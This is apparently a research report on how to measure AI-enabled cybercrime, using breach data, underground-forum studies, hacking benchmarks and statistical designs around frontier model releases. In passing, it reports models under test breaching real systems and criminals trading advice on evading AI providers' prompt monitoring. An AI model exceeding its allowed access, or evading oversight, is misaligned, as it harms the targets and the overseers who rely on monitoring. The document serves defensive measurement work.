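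However, the 16% is a share of breaches, so it would not change if phishing and every other kind of attack all doubled. In an appendix to the report, Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist, warns against reading such figures as probabilities. The figures cover only organisations that suffered a breach, noticed it and had it reported. They leave out failed attempts, so they cannot show how much phishing criminals sent.

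Underreporting can hide a surge in attacks only if the share that victims report falls. If they report a steady 20%, the totals are far too low but the trend is right. AI might reduce that share, though, because a better-written message is harder to recognise as fraud. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 reports could come from 10,000 messages of which recipients recognise and report 20%, or from 20,000 messages of which they recognise and report 10%. The FBI's complaint data and Verizon's breach data can't rule this out, because both leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

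Some evidence suggests large losses per victim. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) cites FBI figures of $16.6 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2024 and, for 2025, more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud with losses above $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Verizon would miss much of this harm because it excludes crimes against individuals that do not also affect an organisation's data or systems. Showing that AI made fraud more costly would require a comparison with similar frauds committed without AI. The $40,000 average may also be too high, because people who lose a lot of money are probably more likely to complain. The 2025 figures cover all AI-enabled fraud, and phishing is only part of that.

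Criminals may also have moved to other channels. In the phishing drills that Verizon examined, the median success rate for voice calls and text messages was 40% higher than for email. In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon describes success as "up 40%", which sounds like a rise over time. Verizon counts pretexting, in which the attacker deceives the victim in a live conversation, separately from phishing, and attackers got in that way in 6% of breaches. If AI led attackers to switch from mass emails to live conversations, the phishing figure could stay level or fall while deception as a whole increased.

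Such categories also change. Verizon first included pretexting in its list of the ways breaches begin this year, and that change alone lowered the share that began with stolen credentials from 16% to 13%. The published share fell from 22% last year to 13% this year, so a third of the fall came from the new definition.

The bottleneck explanation has held up fairly well for attacks on organisations, at least until late 2025. It is much less secure for fraud against individuals, because the complaints point to serious losses that the breach data barely cover.

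### Establishing what part AI played

Victims see the message or the locked files, which seldom show what software the attacker used to prepare them. Verizon asks whether an organisation under attack could notice the use of AI at all. Its figures on AI therefore come from 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026, rather than from the breaches. These figures cannot independently confirm Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, which covers almost the same period. Two of that study's three authors are also among Verizon's research partners.

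For each technique that attackers wanted AI to help with, Verizon also counted how many malicious programs in the ATT&CK catalogue already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. Most of these attackers were therefore asking AI for something that existing tools could already do. The comparison does not show whether they would have managed without AI, or as quickly. Because it uses a catalogue of known techniques, it also could not have detected a new one.

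Forensic investigators sometimes find more direct evidence. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that AI coding tools leave logs of users' prompts on the computers where they run, and that the company's researchers have collected a large number of these logs from malicious users. A log can show that an attacker used AI, which tool they used and what they asked for. But researchers obtain logs only from attackers who forget to delete them or do not know they exist, so the collection probably overrepresents careless attackers.

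Without such evidence, estimates can be badly wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* describes a report in which MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security cited an analysis of over 2,800 incidents and claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-enabled. (In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment.) Several prominent security researchers dismissed the claim, and the report was temporarily withdrawn.

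Even a perfect record of AI use would leave open whether the attack would have happened anyway. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with AI and 3% succeed, whereas 2% would have succeeded without it (invented figures). Investigators find AI in all 30 successful attacks, but 20 of them would have occurred regardless, so AI accounts for only 10. In general, if the number of attempts stays the same, the share of successes due to AI is

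(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it. Here the share is one-third. Now suppose that half of the attackers would never have tried without AI. There would then have been 500 attempts and 10 successes, so AI accounts for 20 of the 30 attacks. The incident records would look identical in both cases. To tell them apart, analysts need to know what the attackers would otherwise have done, and one place to look for clues is where attackers talk to each other.

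### What criminals tell each other

The largest study of such conversations, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found much more interest in AI than disruption from it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground and selected 97,895 threads that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and analysed 3,203 in detail. Skilled programmers used chatbots to save time on ordinary coding, much as they would in a legal job. Beginners got little out of chatbots, partly because they could not spot the mistakes and partly because ready-made criminal tools were already available.

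AI had a larger role in fraud. Forum members used it for fake social media accounts, spam websites and romance scams, which were already highly automated. This fits the bottleneck argument, since a lack of programming skill seldom limited these businesses. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims because lonely people could now talk to AI companions instead.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. Programming with Claude had become widespread on the forums from January, as it had in the software industry, but many users complained that they could not make money from what they built. The researchers still found no evidence of major disruption in hacking, but they found that producing convincing phishing emails, images and other routine material had become a far larger use.

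For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) had access to a wider range of forums, including some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal sites, and analysed 163 conversations with 2,264 messages from 21 forums between January and July 2025. Forum members were increasingly curious about AI but doubted that it worked well and worried about its effect on their businesses. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, they also knew that AI companies can store and monitor their prompts, and shared advice on avoiding identification. Fear of being monitored may deter some misuse or push it towards models that nobody monitors.

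The 163 conversations cannot show how common AI use is, because Dupont and colleagues selected them from the results of an AI-powered search for discussions of malicious uses. The search returned 12,707 threads, of which they kept about 1.3%. Hughes and colleagues tested this kind of selection by having a language model pick out threads about AI-assisted programming and comparing these with random samples. About 80% of the model's choices were relevant, but they gave a thoroughly misleading picture of what people on the forums were doing. The random samples contained other, more common uses that nobody had told the model to look for.

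Counting forum threads is a poor way to measure misuse. Discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking for advice because the methods worked. If so, treating fewer posts as a sign of less misuse would get the trend backwards. A small minority of users also writes a large share of the posts. In Sundriyal and colleagues' study of 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments about fraud on Dread, a dark web forum, 8.8% of the 50,761 users had produced 48.4% of the content.

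In the Dread study, people often discussed AI in communities for learning and sharing techniques, but rarely in those for carrying out fraud or laundering the proceeds. AI may do little for the later stages, or people who are stealing money may have less reason to discuss their tools. Anthropic found a similar concentration in the early stages of hacking, and there too the later stages are harder to observe.

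Hughes and colleagues argue that a real breakthrough would have left traces, because someone would have tried to sell it. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports one such trace, a rise since January 2026 in the number of criminals offering to hire or work with specialists who can use AI for them. If this becomes common, one skilled AI user may serve many criminals who never use a chatbot themselves, and a count of users will understate how many people benefit.

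Prices might be a better metric than posts. Hughes and colleagues found people charging for AI-made abusive images of women, and suggest that tracking the price of such services over time could indicate how well safeguards work. A high price would mean that few people can make the images themselves. But the price would also depend on demand, the number of sellers and the risk of arrest, so a rise wouldn't necessarily mean that safeguards had improved.

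Open forums are becoming less informative. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* that criminals now know researchers collect their posts and have moved valuable discussions to private spaces. Bossi and colleagues built a system of AI agents that joins conversations and tries to draw out information. In a controlled test on 100 archived conversations, the system was given only the first post of each and recovered 72.8% of the attack techniques in the original discussions. Using it on live forums could introduce a new bias into the record, because people may boast or lie to a stranger who asks questions, and a show of interest may encourage plans that would otherwise have come to nothing.

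The forum studies and the AI companies' reports disagree less than they seem to. State hackers and professional gangs seldom discuss their work on open forums, while AI companies choose their most notable cases to publish. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers become more productive with AI in late 2025, when beginners on the forums were still struggling. Both can be true if AI helps skilled attackers most, as many forum users believe.

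### How more records can increase bias

Collecting more records reduces random error, but it can leave a selection effect unchanged or even make it worse.

Ransomware's share of breaches in Verizon's data set rose from 44% to 48%, but some of that rise may come from changes in how Verizon collects data. The data set is the largest the company has ever analysed, partly because it improved its bulk collection of data on ransomware gangs and large public extortion campaigns. Verizon acknowledges that common, well-documented types of attack may be overrepresented.

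The effect could be large. Suppose 1,000 breaches occur in a year, of which 200 involve ransomware. A database that captures 10% of each kind contains 20 ransomware cases and 80 others, so it gives the correct share of 20%. The maintainers then add victims that ransomware gangs have publicly named, which raises the number of ransomware cases to 100. The database is now almost twice as large, but the share it gives is 56%. The margin of error covers only random sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows and makes the wrong share look more precise. Verizon's stated margin of 0.9 percentage points for breaches has the same limitation.

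Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem, because they depend heavily on press reports. A cloned voice that deceives a famous company is likely to get an entry, while thousands of small frauds go unmentioned. If journalists become more interested in AI, the number of entries can rise even if crime does not. These databases are useful for discovering new kinds of misuse, but not for estimating how often misuse occurs.

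Decoys, or honeypots, avoid some of these problems. They are computers that researchers set up to attract attackers. A decoy has no legitimate users, so almost all activity on it is suspicious, and researchers don't need a victim to notice or report an attack. They also know how many decoys are online, which provides a denominator. But decoys mostly attract people who scan the internet for any weak target, and an attacker who has chosen a particular hospital or bank may never touch one. Because breaking into a decoy harms nobody, decoys can inform estimates of N and to some extent p, but not of h.

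*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that knowledge of AI-assisted attacks depends on a few sources, including occasional reports by security companies, and that these sources may become less reliable as AI gets better at hacking.

### Estimating the attacks that nobody recorded

Comparing two independent searches can reveal a monitor's detection rate, as in the earlier example of Model A. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. For AI-assisted fraud campaigns, the two catches could be a police list and a security company's list.

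Suppose the police list contains 100 campaigns, the company's list contains 80, and 20 appear on both (all numbers in this example are invented). The company found 20 of the 100 campaigns on the police list, which suggests that it finds about 20% of all campaigns. If its 80 campaigns are 20% of the total, the total is 400. In symbols:

N̂ = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (100 × 80) / 20 = 400

Here N̂ is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of campaigns on both. Together the lists contain 160 different campaigns, so about 240 would be missing from both. Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. A common small-sample version of the formula gives 389, with a 95% confidence interval from about 264 to 513.

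The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a campaign neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Let φ be the chance that a campaign on the police list is also on the company's list, divided by the chance for campaigns in general. If the lists are independent, φ is 1. Otherwise the estimate tends towards the true total divided by φ. With a true total of 400 and lists of the same length as before, the results would be:

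| Relation between the lists | φ | Campaigns on both | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The company passes many of its cases to the police | 2 | 40 | 200 |
| Independent | 1 | 20 | 400 |
| The police leave cases to the company once it is investigating | 0.5 | 10 | 800 |

The lists can be dependent even if the police and the company never communicate. Suppose that 100 of the 400 campaigns are careless and 300 are careful. The police find 70% of the careless campaigns and 10% of the careful ones, or 70 + 30 = 100. The company finds 50% and 10%, or 50 + 30 = 80. If the two search independently within each group, both will find the same 35 careless campaigns and 3 careful ones, or 38 in all. The formula then gives a total of about 211, little more than half the true number, because both searches tend to find the same easy cases.

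Estimating the groups separately solves the problem in this example. The estimate for careless campaigns is 70 × 50 / 35 = 100, and for careful ones it is 30 × 30 / 3 = 300. But the analyst has to know which campaigns are careful, and the second estimate depends on only three campaigns that appear on both lists. One more shared campaign would reduce it from 300 to 225. A third list would allow the analyst to estimate the dependence between pairs of lists, but only with a further assumption about how all three are related. Adding lists cannot account for campaigns that have no chance of appearing on any of them, such as frauds whose victims never realise they have been deceived.

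Lists of AI misuse are often less independent than they look. The 793 users in Verizon's analysis and the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study, for example, came from the same investigators. If all 793 users are also among the 832 accounts, the formula estimates that there are 793 × 832 / 793 = 832 malicious hackers on Anthropic's platform, even if the investigators missed many others.

Analysts also have to recognise the same campaign when it appears on two lists. If they missed 5 of the 20 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 400 to 533. Verizon removes identifying details from its records to protect victims, and says it cannot link a publicly known breach to its own data. An AI company may know an attacker's account but not the victim's name. A trusted body, such as a national cybersecurity agency, could receive identifying details from the holders of both lists and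 publish only the number of matches.

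## What changed in the field when stronger models were released

Crime statistics and forum posts usually change gradually and for many reasons, but the release of a much stronger AI model gives analysts a specific date before and after which to compare them. If performance tests show a jump in capability on that date, and the tests do predict harm, measures of harm should later rise above their earlier trend.

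The comparison has to be with the trend rather than with the last figure before the release:

effect of the release = value observed afterwards − value on the earlier trend

In an invented example, attackers carry out 100 attacks a month when a model comes out, and the number has been growing by 5 each month. Three months later, there are 130 attacks a month. The trend alone would have brought the number to 115, so the model's estimated effect is 15 attacks a month, not 30. Those 15 may have another cause that began at the same time.

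### The jump in test scores

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The company withheld it from the public but, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model builds working attacks on software flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

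Some observers thought the two models were about equal, partly because evaluators had tested an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing members received. Calibrating a test against misuse data requires the test score of the version that people actually used.

The measured improvement also depends on the test. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 flaws that developers had already fixed. Given two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for 157, while Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 built one for 15. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller difference on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16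 for Opus 4.6, and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. An analyst who expected successful attacks to rise in proportion to test scores would predict a tenfold increase from the first result and a 38% increase from the second. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

### More flaws found, with more money spent

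Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large software organisations added to the public CVE catalogue. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In a later count, Epoch AI (2026) found about 1,550 serious flaws in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before the announcement.

This increase does not measure capability, because spending on the search rose at the same time. In simplified form:

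flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

A 262% increase means 3.6 times as many flaws. That could happen if spending tripled and the new model found 20% more flaws per dollar, or if spending rose by 20% and the model found three times as many per dollar. Anthropic had offered Glasswing members up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI was funding similar work. Epoch AI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws is uncertain.

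The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, saw little advantage in Mythos. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that someone with access to Mythos had scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code for him. The scan produced five supposedly confirmed security flaws. Curl's security team accepted one, at low severity, and judged that three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than those tools.

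But those tools had already searched curl and removed the easier flaws, so it was a hard test for any later tool. The result also came from a single scan of one program. A fair comparison would require running old and new models on the same version of the code.

Curl's later history shows how much a project's own rules can affect such counts. The maintainers accepted no security reports in July 2026 because they needed a rest. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that they were about to publish 22 flaws, including the first since 2023 that they rated high severity. In November, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 more. The team accepted five, all low severity, but Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw. Some of the 40 rejected reports might have counted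 a year earlier.

All these figures come from defenders. Analysts use them as a stand-in for attackers' results because attackers do not publish the flaws they find. The two groups may be similarly successful at finding flaws with the same model, but attacks become less likely to succeed when a defender finds and fixes a flaw, and more likely to succeed when an attacker finds it first. A count of published flaws alone therefore cannot show whether harm is rising or falling.

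### Whether attackers used the flaws

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined more directly whether attackers went on to use flaws that AI had found, by checking 1,061 of them against the list of exploited flaws kept by the security company VulnCheck. Attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. Garrity also traced 126 published flaws to the more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic had reported through Glasswing, and attackers had used one of the 126. Like the sensor data behind EPSS, the list records the use of a flaw but not the damage that followed.

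Garrity compares the 1.3% with 1.4% for all flaws, and concludes that flaws found by AI do not seem more likely to be attacked. But the two figures measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws of any age added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, divided by the number published in that period. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of the study, shows that about 30% of the flaws added had been public for more than a year. Most flaws found by AI have probably not been public that long, so attackers have had less time to use them. A fair comparison would follow both groups for the same period after publication. The 1.3% is also imprecise because it is based on only 14 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.8% to 2.2%.

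Other measures provide mixed evidence on whether attacks increased. The Google Threat Intelligence Group figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix is available.

| Source and measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| VulnCheck: median time from publication to known attack | 120 days | 80 days (January–June) |
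| VulnCheck: share attacked by the day of publication | 28.9% | 23.4% (January–June) |
| Google: exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 (January–August) |
| Google: exploited zero-days per month | 8 | 11 (January–August) |

Google's averages for 2026 include three months before the Mythos announcement, so they do not cleanly separate the periods before and after it. The zero-day average also depends heavily on August, when attackers used 22. Over the previous seven months, the average was 9 or 10 a month, close to the 2025 level. August might be the start of a real increase, but one month is not enough to tell.

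Attacks were also increasing before Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 counted 146 newly published serious flaws under attack in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. If attacks had already doubled in a year, the rise of about 70% in Google's monthly average doesn't show that they accelerated, although the two companies count different flaws.

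Nor does the fall in VulnCheck's median prove that attackers are working faster. Suppose attackers use 1% of flaws in the first six months after publication and another 1% in the next six. When developers publish 10,000 flaws every half-year, half of the 200 under attack are new. If the latest half-year brings 20,000, attackers use 200 new flaws and 100 older ones. The typical attacked flaw is now younger, although attackers treat each flaw exactly as before. (These numbers are invented.)

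Figures for the third quarter cover a period entirely after the announcement. CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026) reports that the Russian security company Kaspersky found 21% more Windows users and 37% more Linux users encountering exploits than in the previous quarter. Rapid7, however, found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it followed. Christiaan Beek, one of its vice-presidents, said that a sharp rise in the discovery of flaws had not led to a sharp rise in attacks (Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026)). Neither company's figures establish what Mythos contributed.

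AI has made it harder to count publicly available exploit code, which might otherwise be an early sign of attacks. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 supposed exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. Fakes written by AI had become common, and many of the files the team rejected contained no exploit code. A raw count would therefore rise even if nobody had written more working exploits.

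An attack's timing can also lead analysts to attribute it to the wrong model. Google discovered a criminal group that had used AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and CyberScoop reported that Google was confident the model was neither Mythos nor its own Gemini. An analyst who knew only that the case emerged soon after the Mythos announcement might have attributed it to Mythos. By contrast, when some models under test breached real systems in 2026, their developers knew the model, its test scores and the outcome, which are rarely all known.

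### Reasons for a low count

There is little sign so far that attacks on flaws found by AI are few because defenders fixed the flaws in time. Garrity (2026) found that developers had released only 27 patches for 1,611 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by 21 July. The true number is probably higher, since Anthropic had not updated the ledger and Garrity had traced 126 published flaws to the project. But a patch protects only those who install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws known to be under attack, and 107 days to patch others.

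Restricted access is a more convincing explanation. Attackers could not openly use Mythos Preview, and freely downloadable models were weaker. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) placed the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, between those of two Claude models that were released four to seven months before it and were both weaker than Mythos Preview. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available between November 2026 and May 2027. If they are right, a study that ended in mid-2026 could not have measured the effect of ordinary criminals using such a model.

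The count may also be low because attackers have not yet exploited some of the flaws that they eventually will. Among the 495 exploited flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, attackers had used about 39% within a month of publication. If every flaw found by AI had been public for one month and followed the same pattern, the 14 known cases would eventually become about 36. The flaws have actually been public for different lengths of time, so this only roughly indicates how much a count can grow.

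Finally, the additional flaws may be of little use to attackers. Stenberg observes that AI tends to find problems in curl that no user has ever encountered. Attackers may also already have more flaws than they can use. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen sharply. This resembles the bottleneck argument about phishing.

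Google's data suggest that flaws found by AI are often dangerous. Half of those it identified would let an attacker run programs remotely on the victim's computer, compared with 26% of other flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes one that attackers used within four days of its publication. Google says much of the difference arises because researchers tend to direct AI at critical software. Its list of flaws found by AI is incomplete because the CVE catalogue has no standard way to record that AI found a flaw.

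### Adding a comparison group

A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of a model from other events that happened at the same time. A comparison group that did not get the model helps, because the other events should affect both groups. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the group with access) − (change in the group without access)

In an invented example, firms with a new model go from 40 published flaws a month to 100, while similar firms without it go from 40 to 55. The estimated effect of the model is 60 − 15 = 45 flaws a month. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the model.

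Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, applied the method to Glasswing. The firms with access were large American technology firms, and the main comparison group was Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded. Firms with access published more than twice as many flaws as they would have if they had followed the comparison group. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, but the number of exploited flaws did not change.

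The share of published flaws that attackers use may therefore have fallen mostly because firms published more flaws. To take invented counts, if attackers use 14 of 1,000 published flaws, the share is 1.4%. If firms then publish 2,800 flaws and attackers still use 14, the share falls to 0.5%. Mosk suggests that Mythos helped firms find flaws before attackers did. A simpler possible explanation for the unchanged number is that attackers would never have used most of the additional flaws. The study found no sign that publishing the additional flaws had helped attackers.

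The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules and had their own AI tools. Mythos also affected firms that did not have it. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some of that extra work would raise the comparison group's total and make Mythos's effect look smaller than it was.

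Mosk's study includes attacks, but it examines a change in defenders' access. It does not estimate how much misuse increases when attackers get a stronger model.

### Releasing a model in stages

If different groups receive a model on different dates, researchers can check whether the same change follows each release. An unrelated event might coincide with one release date but is unlikely to coincide with five. Glasswing expanded in stages. Anthropic launched it on 7 April, IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined, and about 150 more organisations followed on 2 June. But Anthropic did not name the 150, so outside researchers cannot tell which firms received the model in June, and Mosk had to end the comparison with other non-Chinese firms in May. The launch date is also an unreliable starting point, because the first partners were already using the model in March, when the number of their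 published flaws nearly doubled.

A company could study misuse by releasing a new model to countries in random order and comparing confirmed misuse accounts per million accounts in countries with and without it. This would be easier to justify than giving the model to known criminals, since it only delays access for some people. The company would have to keep its safeguards, monitoring and definition of misuse the same everywhere, and include enough countries that one large criminal group could not determine the result. It would also have to stop attackers from getting early access through resellers or stolen accounts. National crime statistics would be a poor measure of the model's effect, because an attacker in one country can rob people in another.

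### Fixing the budget and the prediction

To separate a model's ability from the money spent on it, researchers need to fix the budget. They could give an old model and a new one the same amount to spend on identical copies of the same software, so that neither benefits from the other's work. Cheng and colleagues' test set a two-hour limit, but one model may cost much more than another to run for two hours. Researchers should also try several budgets, because the difference between two models may depend on how much an attacker can afford. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the largest budget it tested.

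Analysts could also register their predictions before a release, stating which measure they expect to change, by how much and by what date. Otherwise they can interpret almost any result as a success for the test, saying that the model helped attackers if attacks rise or helped defenders if attacks fall. Choosing the measure afterwards is just as risky. If a release has no effect and analysts check ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will appear to change.

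VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month of publication would suit such a prediction because it has been stable at about 200 per half-year. Before models like Mythos become widely available, analysts might predict that the count will exceed 250 in the following half-year (an invented threshold). Chance alone would seldom move it by more than about 30. Analysts would also have to specify which version of the data they will use, since records change. For example, Epoch AI's count of serious flaws for one month before Mythos rose from about 440 to 490 when organisations revised their severity ratings.

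### When attackers adopt slowly

All these designs lose power if attackers take a long time to start using a new model. Let E be the effect once all the attackers who will ever adopt the model have done so, and A(t) the share of them who have adopted it t months after release. In the simplest case:

effect at time t = A(t) × E

If full adoption of a model by attackers would increase the number of exploited flaws by 50%, but only 10% of attackers have adopted it after three months, the increase by then would be 5%. At Google's rate of 18 exploited flaws a month, a quarter would normally have 54, and chance could easily move that by 14 in either direction. A 5% increase would add about 3 flaws, too few to detect, while the full 50% increase would add 27 and be clearly visible.

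Slow adoption also makes a staged release less informative. If one country gets the model three months before another, and A(t) is 10% after three months and 25% after six, a comparison six months after the first release captures only 25% − 10% = 15% of the full effect.

Waiting longer would give more attackers time to adopt the model, but it would also give other causes, including newer models, time to affect misuse. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and by July OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, which Epoch AI also placed far above the earlier trend. If attackers typically need a year to change their tools, analysts can estimate the combined effect of several releases but not the effect of each. For a model with restricted access, they would do better to count from when attackers can first use something equally capable. That may be months after the announcement,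 and it has no single date.

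## Tests built from records of real misuse

Crime figures can take many months to reflect the release of a new model, but records of earlier misuse can improve a test before anyone runs it. Researchers can use these records to choose tasks that resemble what attackers do and to decide how much each task counts towards the score. This is the most developed practical use of field data so far. It falls short of what Goldstein and Sastry suggested, because a test made of realistic tasks may still predict harm poorly.

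### From 12,000 records to 50 challenges

Google DeepMind used misuse records to design a set of hacking tests. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google Threat Intelligence Group, and with the group's wider records of cyber incidents. They selected seven typical patterns of attack, including phishing, malware and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or network with traffic. They set priorities by how much damage an attack could do and how likely it was. They judged likelihood from the AI-assisted activity of known hacking groups from more than 20 countries, so criminals whom Google did not track probably had little influence on the choice.

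The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take the most time, labour or expertise, where help from AI could matter most. They drew up a first list from Mandiant's detailed reconstructions of past attacks.

To check the list, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They assumed a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. They estimated the working days and direct expenses for each stage, and the researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

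| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reconnaissance: gathering information about the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation: preparing the tools | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery: getting the tools to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation: using a weakness to break in | 4 | 10% |
| Installation: securing lasting access | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control: directing the tools remotely | 3 | 6% |
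| Actions on objectives: stealing data or doing damage | 5 | 18% |

With only 13 attacks, a single case can change an average a lot. The last stage cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 when the researchers left out SolarWinds.

Finally, the team chose 50 hacking challenges that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. They came from a private collection owned by the company Pattern Labs, so models could not have learned the answers from published copies. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hardest. (The first version of the paper put the number solved at 12, and the introduction still does.) Its success rate was 40% on staying hidden, 30% on developing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but Google's later models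 have far outperformed it.

Field data made the benchmark's content more realistic. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, observe that existing tests often neglected how attackers hide and keep their access to a network, although AI may be particularly effective at these tasks. This gap seems to have mattered, since most of the attackers in Anthropic's later study of banned accounts used AI to avoid detection.

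However, Rodriguez and colleagues did not check whether the scores predict harm. For example, they could have used the success rates above to predict that AI would help attackers hide much more than it would help them exploit flaws, then checked that prediction against a year of incidents.

### What AI saves an attacker

The framework also proposes a score for how much an AI model would reduce the cost of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical purchases, and the researchers would track the cost of a "basket of cyber goods", made up of typical attacks, with more weight on common tasks. In simplified form, the saving on one attack is:

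saving = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c₇a₇

Here c is a stage's share of the total cost, and a is the proportion of that share that AI removes. With the average shares in the table, a model that halved the cost of weaponisation would save an attacker 18% of the total cost, while one that halved the cost of command and control would save 3%.

A model that solves 30% of malware challenges may reduce the cost of developing malware by more or less than 30%. An attacker may have to check every answer, which adds work, or may save time even when the model fails to finish. Google has since asked experts to estimate directly how much of each stage AI could automate. This avoids treating a test score as a cost reduction, but it relies on the experts' judgment instead of a measurement.

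The cost of an attack can also affect the number of attacks, N. If the cost falls by 20%, a gang with a fixed budget can afford 25% more attacks (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). But a gang that already has enough money to attack every suitable target may not launch any more. Incident records could help analysts find out which response is more common, provided they also had some measure of what the attacks cost.

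### Google's later tests

The 50 challenges became part of Google's regular safety testing, and the company retired its other hacking tests because they added little information. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concentrates on the 12 hardest. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. That was enough to pass an alert threshold, a sign that a model may be approaching a dangerous level of ability. Google still concluded that the model had not reached that level, partly because of its results on a second, more realistic set of challenges.

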